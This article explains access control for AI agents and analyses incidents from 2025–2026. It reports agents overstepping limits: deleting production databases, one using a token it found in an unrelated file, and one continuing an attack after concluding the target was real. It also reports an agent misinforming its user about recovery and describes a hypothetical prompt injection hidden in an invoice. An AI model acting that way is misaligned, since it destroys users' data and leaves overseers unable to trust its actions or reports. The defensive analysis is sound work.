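# Identity and access management for AI agents at design, build and run time

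## What access control for AI agents involves, and what shifting it left means

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of computer security that determines who may use which systems and data, and what they may do there. Organisations built it for the people who work for them and the programs they run, and it does not suit AI agents well. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A tool call, such as a database search, a payment or an email, is a request from the agent that makes another system read, write, compute or send something.

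*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool call as its unit of analysis because that is when a model's plan becomes an action that other people can see and that can harm them. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Each call to such a tool requires a decision about whether the agent may take that action for that person at that time.

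An organisation can settle some of an agent's access control when it designs the agent and some when it builds and tests it, but the rest has to wait until the agent is running. "Shifting left" means moving a check to an earlier stage of development.

### One request, from user to service

Suppose Priya works in the accounts department of a wholesaler. She asks the company's agent to find the March invoice from their packaging supplier and email it to the auditor. The agent has one tool that searches the company's invoice archive and another that sends email.

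Before the agent does anything for Priya, the company's systems have to authenticate her, which means establishing that she is Priya. She presents a credential, in this case a password and a code from her phone. A credential is anything a principal uses to prove who it is or what it may do, so it can also be a key, a certificate or a token. A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. The agent is therefore a principal too, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats authenticating the agent as a separate job from authenticating the user. The archive needs assurance that the request comes from the genuine agent software, and evidence that Priya asked the agent to act for her.

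That evidence is usually an access token, a credential that a service reads to find out what its holder may do. It normally expires after a set time. An authorisation server, the company's central system for granting access, issues the token once Priya has signed in and agreed. The token includes a scope, which names the permitted kinds of access, such as "read invoices". Most services follow a standard called OAuth for this exchange.

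The model now writes a tool call that names the search tool, the supplier and the month. Ordinary software around the model sends the call and the token to the archive. The archive checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that its scope covers reading, and that company policy lets Priya see this supplier's invoices. This is authorisation, the decision whether a principal may take a particular action. Access control is the wider term for the rules and machinery that express and enforce such decisions. Many companies attach permissions to job roles, so that everybody in accounts can read invoices. Others write rules based on attributes of the user, the document and the circumstances.

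Authentication can succeed where authorisation fails. The archive may authenticate both the company's agent and Priya but still refuse the request, because the invoice belongs to a subsidiary whose books she has no right to open. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request, since a scope such as "read invoices" does not specify which invoices or for what purpose.

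Sending the email needs a further permission. Under the principle of least privilege, a principal should get only the access its task requires, which for Priya's task means reading one invoice and sending one message. A careless designer might save time by giving the agent one powerful credential for both the archive and the mail system, valid for a year. This would violate the principle, because the task requires neither the ability to delete invoices nor standing access, meaning permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it.

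The designer could also let the agent sign in as Priya, with her password. The archive's log would then show Priya opening the file, and nobody could later tell her actions from the agent's. South describes this impersonation as common and wants it replaced with delegation, in which the agent receives part of Priya's authority and the records keep both identities.

### Why an agent fits neither kind of account

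Companies already manage two kinds of account. An employee account belongs to a person, who decides what to do with it. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup, whose developers decided in advance what it does.

The security of an employee account depends a good deal on the employee. The company may well have given her access to more files than she needs, and it relies on her to understand her job, notice odd requests and answer for what she does. Access systems built for people reflect this. In Computer Weekly's *Navigating the AI access control minefield*, Aditya Sood of the vendor Aryaka says these systems make access decisions at login, on the assumption that identities are known, bounded and fairly stable. Someone who signs in as an accounts clerk, for example, will probably do accounting work.

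A service account does not need judgement because its program makes no choices. A reviewer can read the backup program's code, list every system it contacts, and grant exactly the permissions it needs. The list stays correct until a developer changes the program.

Neither arrangement works for the agent. Its language model selects each tool call during the task, so a reviewer can't know in advance which calls Priya's request will produce, and the same request on another day may lead to different calls. The agent also has to interpret imprecise instructions. South contrasts a button click, which clearly and auditably records what the user wanted, with a scanned invoice and a spoken command, or a long email thread forwarded with a line of instruction. The agent has to work out from such material how much authority the user meant to hand over.

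The agent also acts for other people, often many of them, whereas a backup program has one owner and one set of permissions. Priya's colleagues in sales use the same agent, but they should not have access to the invoice archive. If the agent uses a single account with enough access for everybody, a salesperson can use it to get invoices they could not open directly. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

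The agent also reads the supplier's invoice, which comes from outside the company. Its text goes into the same model that received Priya's request. Suppose the invoice contains a line in small white type asking the reader to forward this year's invoices to an outside address. A clerk would ignore or report the line, but the model may act on it. Text in an agent's data that the model treats as instructions is called prompt injection.

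Prompt injection is an access problem, and more than a quirk of language models, because the agent holds a valid token. When the agent follows the hidden line, it sends the archive a request with its own genuine credentials, on behalf of a user who has signed in. The request passes authentication, and it also passes authorisation if only the scope is checked. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way round authorisation, a version of the confused deputy in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. They observe that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

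Sources disagree about how much of existing IAM is suitable for agents. Sood calls current systems misaligned with agents, but he works for a vendor, and vendors gain when customers think their current systems are inadequate. South argues that an agent contacting a service is a client application like any other, and that the existing OAuth framework works well where one organisation controls both the agent and the tools, and the user is present while the agent works. The framework may fall short where agents cross organisational boundaries, run unattended for long periods, or serve several people at once. South's more measured view seems the better one, and it means that Priya's company can do most of what it needs with existing components, provided it decides early enough what the agent is for.

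### Design, build and run time

Access control work for AI agents goes from design to build to run time, and the people doing it know different things at each stage.

Designers know the agent's purpose, the tools it will have and the data those tools can reach. They can decide, for example, that an agent that finds and sends invoices does not need the ability to delete them. They do not yet know who will use the agent or what those users will ask it to do.

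At build time, the team has the code, the configuration, the access rules and the tests. They can now check whether the software follows the design, for example by sending the archive a delete request with the agent's credential and confirming that the archive rejects it. This is also when they can first see a mistake in a rule, such as a scope that covers all documents when the designer meant only invoices.

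Some checks are possible only at run time, when the system has the actual user, request and context. These include whether Priya still works in accounts, whether the address in the email is really the auditor's, and whether the instruction to send the email came from her or from a supplier's document. A component called the policy enforcement point intercepts each tool call and enforces the decision the rules produce.

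Jacob Connell of the security company Quorum Cyber writes in Computer Weekly that, traditionally, a user or service that receives a token can keep using it until it expires, sometimes for hours or days, and the platform never rechecks whether the holder's standing has changed. He wants current conditions checked every time a token is used. Careful design cannot replace this run-time check, because the facts it uses do not exist at design time.

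### Where "shifting left" comes from

Diagrams of software projects run from left to right, from requirements and design to release. The software engineer Larry Smith named the idea of moving work leftwards in *Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001), an article for the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*. The article describes the division between developers and quality assurance, the department that tested their work. Developers would write code for some weeks, assemble a version and hand it over. The testers then reported what was broken, often to the developers' managers and through a slow tracking system meant for customers' complaints.

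Smith joined a development team at Digital (later Compaq) while it was still writing its specification. The team happened to be working on access control, building a new login system for the company's version of Unix. He wrote the test specification alongside the functional one, and began coding the authorisation tests when the developers began coding the authorisation software. Because he joined so early, he could request extra system log messages with one line in the specification. These made it possible to test automatically whether the new code had run. He thought the same change would have been a nuisance, and probably impractical, later in the project.

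He reported that on most versions he could cut the test department's hardware needs by at least 75 percent, because he had already run his tests 10 to 20 times on the developers' machines. He kept full test runs for critical versions, such as the last before customers received the product, in case two separate changes interfered with each other. So shifting left originally meant adding early tests and cutting back the late ones. His evidence is his own account of one project on which he ran the tests.

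Security specialists later adopted the term. Wheeler (2022), in *For More Secure Code, Cybersecurity Needs to Shift Left*, defines it as fixing root causes by improving earlier processes. His example is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations ran on their networks. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building the product, so defences in the customers' operations came too late. His list of what developers should learn puts least privilege under architectural design and automated vulnerability checks under verification before release.

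According to South, MCP, by contrast, did not include authentication in its initial design, and the standard's developers began adding it after users and engineers raised the issue.

### Whether late fixes really cost more

Smith summed up his case as "Bugs are cheap when caught young". He said it was well known that bugs found early are easier and cheaper to fix, but gave no source. The usual reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual, and anyone fixing it late has to correct them all.

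The figure usually cited with this reasoning comes from Boehm and Basili (2001). *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* opens with the claim that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. Boehm's 1987 version of the claim did not include "often". Boehm and Basili added it because the ratio appeared closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and because good architecture lowered it even for large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules. People who repeat the figure tend to omit these qualifications.

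Another version of the figure is attributed to IBM. In *Rubric*, a research note on the claim's origin, Laurent Bossavit traced it through a software engineering textbook by Roger Pressman. The textbook says that an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and between 60 and 100 after release. Pressman cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which was an internal training programme for IBM's employees. Bossavit concludes that the project data behind the notes, if they exist, are no more recent than 1981 and could go back to 1967.

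The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, which advises the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has since come to much the same view. Its *Secure By Design* (2024) reported no evidence that the IBM institute had been an official research body and described the cost factors behind Boehm's estimate as unclear. The committee noted that people in the field generally accept that finding flaws early saves money, and called for new studies to test this. If those studies show no measurable financial effect, the committee said, it might make sense to stop arguing for secure development on economic grounds.

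Boehm's figure has a better-documented origin than IBM's. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced it to large 1970s systems at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. But nobody can recheck it, because the studies did not publish their data points. Most later citations lead back to the same few works. In one table that its compilers presented as a summary of nine studies, only one source had real project data behind it.

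Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers all followed the Team Software Process, in which they log their working time in minutes and record the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers calculated the time to fix a defect by dividing the time a team spent on a review or test session by the number of defects it dealt with in that session.

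The steep rise did not appear. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes each to fix when developers caught them in design review, 13 minutes in system testing and 14 in acceptance testing, the last step before delivery. Requirements errors took 13 minutes in review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, but individual fix times varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes in requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

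These results have limits. The Team Software Process strongly emphasizes early review, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that promotes it. Most of the projects were small or medium-sized, with a median length of about two months. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, whereas the famous ratio compares design with released software. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies already showed 40-fold and 100-fold increases before delivery, so some sign of the effect should have appeared in their data. That is a fair answer to the older studies, but it leaves the cost of repairing software in use unmeasured. They do not claim that the effect never occurs, and they allow that it may persist in very large systems. A company planning an agent can reasonably expect some late repairs to be expensive, but it has no sound basis for estimating how many times more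 they will cost than early ones.

### A permission never granted

The better argument for early access control, which doesn't depend on the multiple, is that fixing a permission doesn't undo the harm done before the fix. If Priya's agent can delete invoices and somebody tricks it into doing so, changing the permission afterwards may take ten minutes, but the invoices will still be gone.

If the agent never had permission to delete records, the archive refuses the request, whether the model misunderstood Priya, chose a strange route to her goal or followed an instruction in white text in a PDF. This matters because testing is inherently incomplete. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee notes that many security checks look for individual defects in code and cannot find all, or even most, of the defects of a given class. The same must be true of testing every sentence that might mislead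 a language model. Withholding the delete permission prevents the deletion whichever sentence misleads the model, including one nobody has thought of, provided the archive itself enforces the restriction and the agent has no other way to reach the same records.

Agents are useful because they can handle requests their designers did not foresee, but this also makes it hard to set their permissions in advance. A designer who does not know what users will ask has to choose between an agent that fails at reasonable requests and one with more access than any single request needs. South even describes granting permission in advance to a flexible agent as at odds with least privilege. How serious the problem is depends on how well the designer can predict the agent's tasks. It is small for an agent that finds and sends invoices, but much larger for a general assistant with access to all of a company's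 files, because the designer can predict very little of what users will ask it to do.

Even in the easy case, some dangerous permissions have to stay. Priya's agent needs to send mail to do its job, and the hidden line in the invoice is an instruction to send mail. The designer can stop this attack by restricting the mail tool to a list of approved addresses, but the agent could still send the auditor the wrong supplier's invoice, because the design doesn't specify which one Priya asked for.

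## Access failures in real deployments, and the stage at which each could have been caught

Between July 2025 and July 2026, five incidents became public in enough detail to reconstruct what access an agent had and when someone could have restricted it. In three, a coding agent deleted something people were using. In the fourth, models under test reached the open internet from an environment their testers believed was sealed. In the fifth, attackers stole a chat agent's credentials and used them without involving its model. Most of the accounts come from a company involved or from an aggrieved customer, so they are more reliable on what access existed than on who was to blame.

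### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs the site SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from a user's description. According to an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and its database were both hosted on Replit, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted a database of executive contacts. The article was based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

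Lemkin complained, in a post that The Stack reproduced, that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent could still write to the production database, which held the live data, even though its development work needed only a copy.

The agent then misinformed Lemkin about the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that it first ruled out a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state), but that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The interview article instead credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr later pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

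Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Replit could have separated the databases when it designed the platform, which would have prevented the deletion however the model interpreted the freeze. Lemkin had much less opportunity to separate them, because he had built everything with the tools Replit gave him.

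Nine months later, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells reservation software to car rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

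It did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete data. One request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the production volume within nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of their bookings.

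Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. He bases part of his explanation on what he calls the agent's confession, a text the model produced when he asked why it had deleted the volume. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The text quotes one of the agent's standing rules, which prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane considers the rule broken. The deletion did violate its spirit, but the wording didn't cover it because the agent didn't use Git to delete the volume. He concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API.

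In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with much of this. He writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available, but disputes Crane's claim that Railway had no narrower tokens. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but its token-creation page did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

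This addresses only part of Crane's complaint. Crane wanted to limit what the token could do, but the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work, from the whole account down to one environment within a project. A token for PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the volume, and changing the live service's domains would presumably have required such a token. Only Railway's OAuth option, meant for third-party apps, has more detailed permissions.

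Abdelwahab admits to a second design fault. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had found this out before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier, and an employee confirmed that the grace period applied only to the dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

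If Railway had designed the API with that delay, the deletion would have been an inconvenience. PocketOS could have found the problem at build time by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the domain token, though someone would have had to suspect the token first.

### A role with more access than expected

In December 2025 an outage interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, citing four sources. According to PC Gamer's summary of that report, *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, and the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". One of them, a senior employee whom The Stack also quotes, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

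Amazon rejected this account. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that, according to Amazon, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

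The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro could have chosen the deletion, as the sources say, using a role that should not have permitted it, as Amazon says. Amazon is right that the excess permission would have been a fault whoever held it, but its claim that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence is harder to accept. An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without harm because she never thinks of deleting a live environment as a repair. If the sources are right, the excess permission led to an outage because the tool chose that repair. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but one outage can neither support nor refute a claim about rates.

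Amazon said the permissions were broader than expected, which suggests it could have caught the error at build time by comparing the role's permissions with those it expected. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

### A test environment with an open connection

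AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually by telling a model to break into a fictional target inside an isolated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such tests, which ran in an environment operated by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some models came across real systems, treated them as part of the exercise, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

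Neither company noticed at the time. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Six of those runs had caused the three incidents. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity.

The models' own judgement was an unreliable safeguard. The oldest of the three models continued its attack after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. The newest stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already compromised a system. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In a later assessment, it added that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment, its term for behaviour at odds with what the developers intended.

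Before the first run, someone could have tested the environment by trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines, which would have been far easier than testing the model. Anthropic writes that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would live monitoring of the runs.

A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor each run. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may be false. For its own tests, it has built an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the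 tool call runs. The account of what went wrong is still mainly Anthropic's own, though it was planning an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR.

### Stolen credentials

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. These connections relied on OAuth access tokens and on refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

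In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of Salesloft's customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, dates the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records in each account and exported large volumes of them, including user details and support cases. They then searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

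Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, which cut off this route. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but didn't mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who thought reconnecting was a precaution therefore had no reason to start replacing the passwords in their support records. Google's researchers widened their warning on 28 August, after finding that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

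The attack involved no prompt injection or mistaken tool call, and testing the chat agent's behaviour would have found nothing wrong. Google's advisory does not explain how the attackers obtained the tokens, so it cannot be used to identify a check at Salesloft that would have stopped them.

The advisory shows how earlier access decisions limited the theft. Through the email integration, the attackers could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. Narrower Salesforce permissions would also have limited the theft, provided Drift could do its job without some of the records. Customers could also have kept passwords and keys out of their support cases. Google recommended searching for these secrets after the theft with scanning tools such as TruffleHog, but the tools work just as well beforehand, and PocketOS could have used one to look for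 tokens in files its coding agent could read. Short-lived credentials would have reduced how long a stolen access token worked, though an attacker can use a stolen refresh token to get new ones.

### The earliest useful control

| Case | Failed control | Earliest stage at which a control would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No separation between the development and production databases | Design: separating them would have prevented the deletion |
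| Drift, August 2025 | Protection of stored tokens that opened customers' systems | Design: narrower access would have limited the theft, not prevented it |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A role with broader permissions than intended | Build: comparing the role with its intended permissions would probably have prevented the outage |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token within the agent's reach, and an API that deleted data at once | Design: a delay in the API would have made the deletion reversible |
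| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Network isolation that nobody had verified | Build: testing the connection before the first run would have exposed the fault |

Drift is the only case in the table where the evidence doesn't point to any early check, by Salesloft or anyone else, that would have prevented the harm. Customers could decide how much access each token gave, but Salesloft held the tokens, and once someone stole them, the remaining defences were detection and revocation at run time.

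According to Anthropic, the models in the OpenAI incident that prompted its review left their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's own models used a connection that was already open. A connection test before the run would have shown that OpenAI's environment was properly sealed. Stronger isolation might have contained the models, but nobody could have checked for that flaw in advance.

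The other four failures look preventable partly because of hindsight. In each, the missing control was an ordinary one that predates AI agents.

### How common the gaps are

Incidents like these become public when a customer complains, a journalist finds sources or a company decides to disclose them, so they don't show how many organisations have the same weaknesses. Surveys are the main evidence on that, and most come from security vendors or from analysts who work with them.

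TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports a survey of 400 security leaders by Omdia, a research firm in the same group as TechTarget. Omdia asked how many distinct agent projects, workflows or deployments they were involved in, each with many agents. The overall figure was 22, and the figure for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees was 16. A slight majority of identity leaders considered agents a separate category of identity from service accounts and API keys. The article names no sponsor, but it discloses that Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors. The survey results indicate how much access companies have to manage, but they don't measure how well companies manage it.

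A more direct figure is that 78 percent of organisations have no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, obtained it from an online survey of 383 IT and security professionals in August and September 2025. Its report, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), discloses that Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. The title also favours the sponsor, since the 79 percent includes people who rated their confidence as moderate.

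The 78 percent figure covers more than AI agents. The survey asked about "AI identities", and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports that most respondents took this to include service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots. Many of them may have been describing how their company handles ordinary software credentials. The same report also states the finding in reverse, that fewer than a quarter of organisations had such policies, so the remaining 78 percent could include companies with an informal or unfinished policy.

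Other survey answers relate more closely to what went wrong in the incidents. About 16 percent of organisations did not track the creation of AI-related identities, and a company cannot review the permissions of an identity it doesn't know about. About 24 percent needed more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. In the Drift theft, a day's delay would have given the attackers another day to export data.

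Sophos, another security vendor, surveyed a much larger sample of 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders. Security Management reports that 71 percent of their organisations had suffered at least one identity-related breach in the previous 12 months. That figure covers employees' accounts as well as software, and the survey linked more than 60 percent of root causes to weak management of human identities. The figure does not show how many breaches involved an AI agent.

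## Design: registering the agent and deciding whose authority it uses

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has, so access control starts with writing a record of the agent before it gets any credentials. The record states what the agent is for, what it may use and who is responsible for it. The designer also has to decide whether the agent will use a person's authority, its own, or both.

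In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's four tools let it read a support ticket, read an order, issue a refund and send an email. It may refund up to €100 without a person's approval, and issue no more than 20 refunds an hour.

### The agent register

An agent register is a company's list of approved agents, with a record for each. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) suggests a simple test of whether the list is good enough. The security team should be able to say which agents the company has, who owns each one, why it exists, which systems it can access and when it should retire. If the team can't, the company already has an agent that nobody governs. The shop's record for its refund agent might look like this:

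| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | refund-agent, a name no other account uses |
| Purpose | Decide refund requests that arrive as support tickets, and tell the customer the outcome |
| Accountable owner | Head of customer service |
| Environment | Production, with a separate record for the test version |
| Model | The exact version the shop tested |
| Tools | Read ticket, read order, issue refund, send email |
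| Data | Support tickets and orders, including customers' names and addresses |
| Sub-agents | None |
| Approval thresholds and limits | A person approves any refund above €100; no more than 20 refunds an hour |
| Review date | Six months after approval, or earlier if the model or tools change |

The shop can use the two refund limits to calculate how much a fault could cost before anyone writes code. Twenty refunds of €100 an hour come to €2,000, or €48,000 if nobody notices the fault for a day. If the shop can't afford to lose that much, it can lower either limit in the record. The calculation assumes that the payment system enforces both limits, and it leaves out larger refunds that a person approves by mistake.

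The owner has to justify the agent's access and decide what to do when something goes wrong. The head of customer service is a better owner for the refund agent than the developer who builds it, because the owner has to judge whether a refund was justified and whether the shop still needs the agent. The research site ABT Labs asks for an accountable executive as well as a named owner, which makes more sense in a large company, where the owner may lack the power to shut an agent down.

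After an incident, investigators need to know which version of the model the agent was using. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May workshop where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. One problem they raised was that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. They then depend on records made beforehand. The workshop report recommends detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers.

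The entry for data should account for what the agent can combine. A ticket in which a customer blames a late return on illness reveals more when somebody reads it alongside her order and home address. An employee might have good reason to see the ticket or the order, but not both.

An agent can hand parts of its work to other agents, called sub-agents. Each would need its own record and limits, and the refund task is too small to justify that.

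ABT Labs makes the register hard to ignore by tying it to credentials. An agent without an entry gets none, and every credential an agent holds must be traceable to its entry. This is a good rule, but it covers only the credentials a company issues to its agents. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that the founder had created for another purpose and left in a file, so even a perfect register might not have prevented the deletion.

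### One approved design, many running copies

The record describes a design, but running copies of it issue the refunds, and the shop may need ten copies in the weeks after Christmas. If each copy counts only its own refunds, together they can issue 200 an hour, and the shop's worst case rises from €2,000 an hour to €20,000. The record should therefore specify that the limit covers all copies together, so the payment system has to count the refunds.

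Logs should record both the design and the copy. Without the copy's identity, the shop can't tell which one misbehaved and may have to stop all ten. Recording the design makes it easier to find the other copies that run the same faulty configuration.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the part of its identity service that deals with agents, makes a similar separation. A company defines a blueprint for a kind of agent and creates individual agent identities from it. An administrator can then set one rule for the whole blueprint or act against a single identity. A company can run several copies of an agent under the same identity, so the shop would still have to decide how many copies should share each one.

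People disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task. The analyst newsletter SACR favours tying identity to the task. In its *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)*, a central broker issues an identity and permissions only when the agent requests an authorised action or is carrying one out, and takes into account the intent behind the prompt.

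An identity that lasts for only one task leaves an attacker nothing to steal between tasks. But a broker that infers intent from a prompt may be manipulated in the same way as the agent, since a hidden instruction can make a theft look like an ordinary refund. Short-lived identities also make patterns harder to see. If the refund agent approves slightly too much on each of 1,000 tickets, the shop needs some lasting identifier to connect them.

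A permanent identity provides that continuity, but if an account outlives its use, someone can take it over unnoticed. Keeping a permanent identifier and giving each running copy a temporary identity and temporary permissions resolves most of the disagreement. Help Net Security's article similarly recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that access for long-lived agents be justified regularly.

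### Whose authority the agent uses

The choice of authority determines whose name appears in the log, what the agent can reach and what an attacker gains by misleading it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, bases the choice on whom the agent works for. An agent that serves the whole business should act under its own authority, while one that carries out a task for a single person should act under delegation, with its own identity and that person's attached to each request. Thakker rules out letting the agent simply use the person's login.

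| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | What the agent can reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's login | The person only | Everything the person can reach | A misled agent misuses all of that access, and the log blames the person |
| Delegation | The person and the agent | Only what both may do | The agent misuses access that both hold but the task doesn't need |
| The agent's own authority | The agent only | Whatever its record permits, whoever is asking | Someone gets the agent to do what they may not do themselves |

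Borrowed logins are common because they are quick to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the agency's cybersecurity blog, says that people now often give agents their personal and work credentials. Many also run an agent on their own computer under their own user account, which lets the agent use everything they can. As with Priya's password, nobody can then tell from the log whether the person or the agent acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that the log also doesn't show whether the agent reached its goal by an unexpected route.

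A borrowed login also makes it impossible to restrict the agent alone. If the refund agent signed in as a support employee, the payment system could not tell the two apart. A €100 refund limit meant for the agent would also apply to the employee, and if she could refund €500, so could the agent.

This arrangement is hard to defend for work that other people depend on. It is easiest to defend when an agent runs on someone's own computer, writing drafts or code in an account that gives no access to anything valuable. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents locally. It suggests a sandbox, a tightly controlled environment that adds the limits the login lacks by letting the agent run commands but reach little else.

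Delegation suits an agent that changes a company's servers at an engineer's request. Thakker would let the agent propose a change and test its effects, but would require a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's work before the change is applied. The agent can do only what both it and the engineer are permitted to do, so neither can use the other to gain access. Their shared permissions may still be much broader than the task requires. If both can read every server's configuration, a malicious instruction can make the agent read them all, even when the engineer asked about one machine.

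An agent acting under its own authority should have a narrow job. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. It works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no particular employee, so it can read the queue but change only each ticket's labels and destination. A customer who misleads the agent can therefore do little more than send a ticket to the wrong department.

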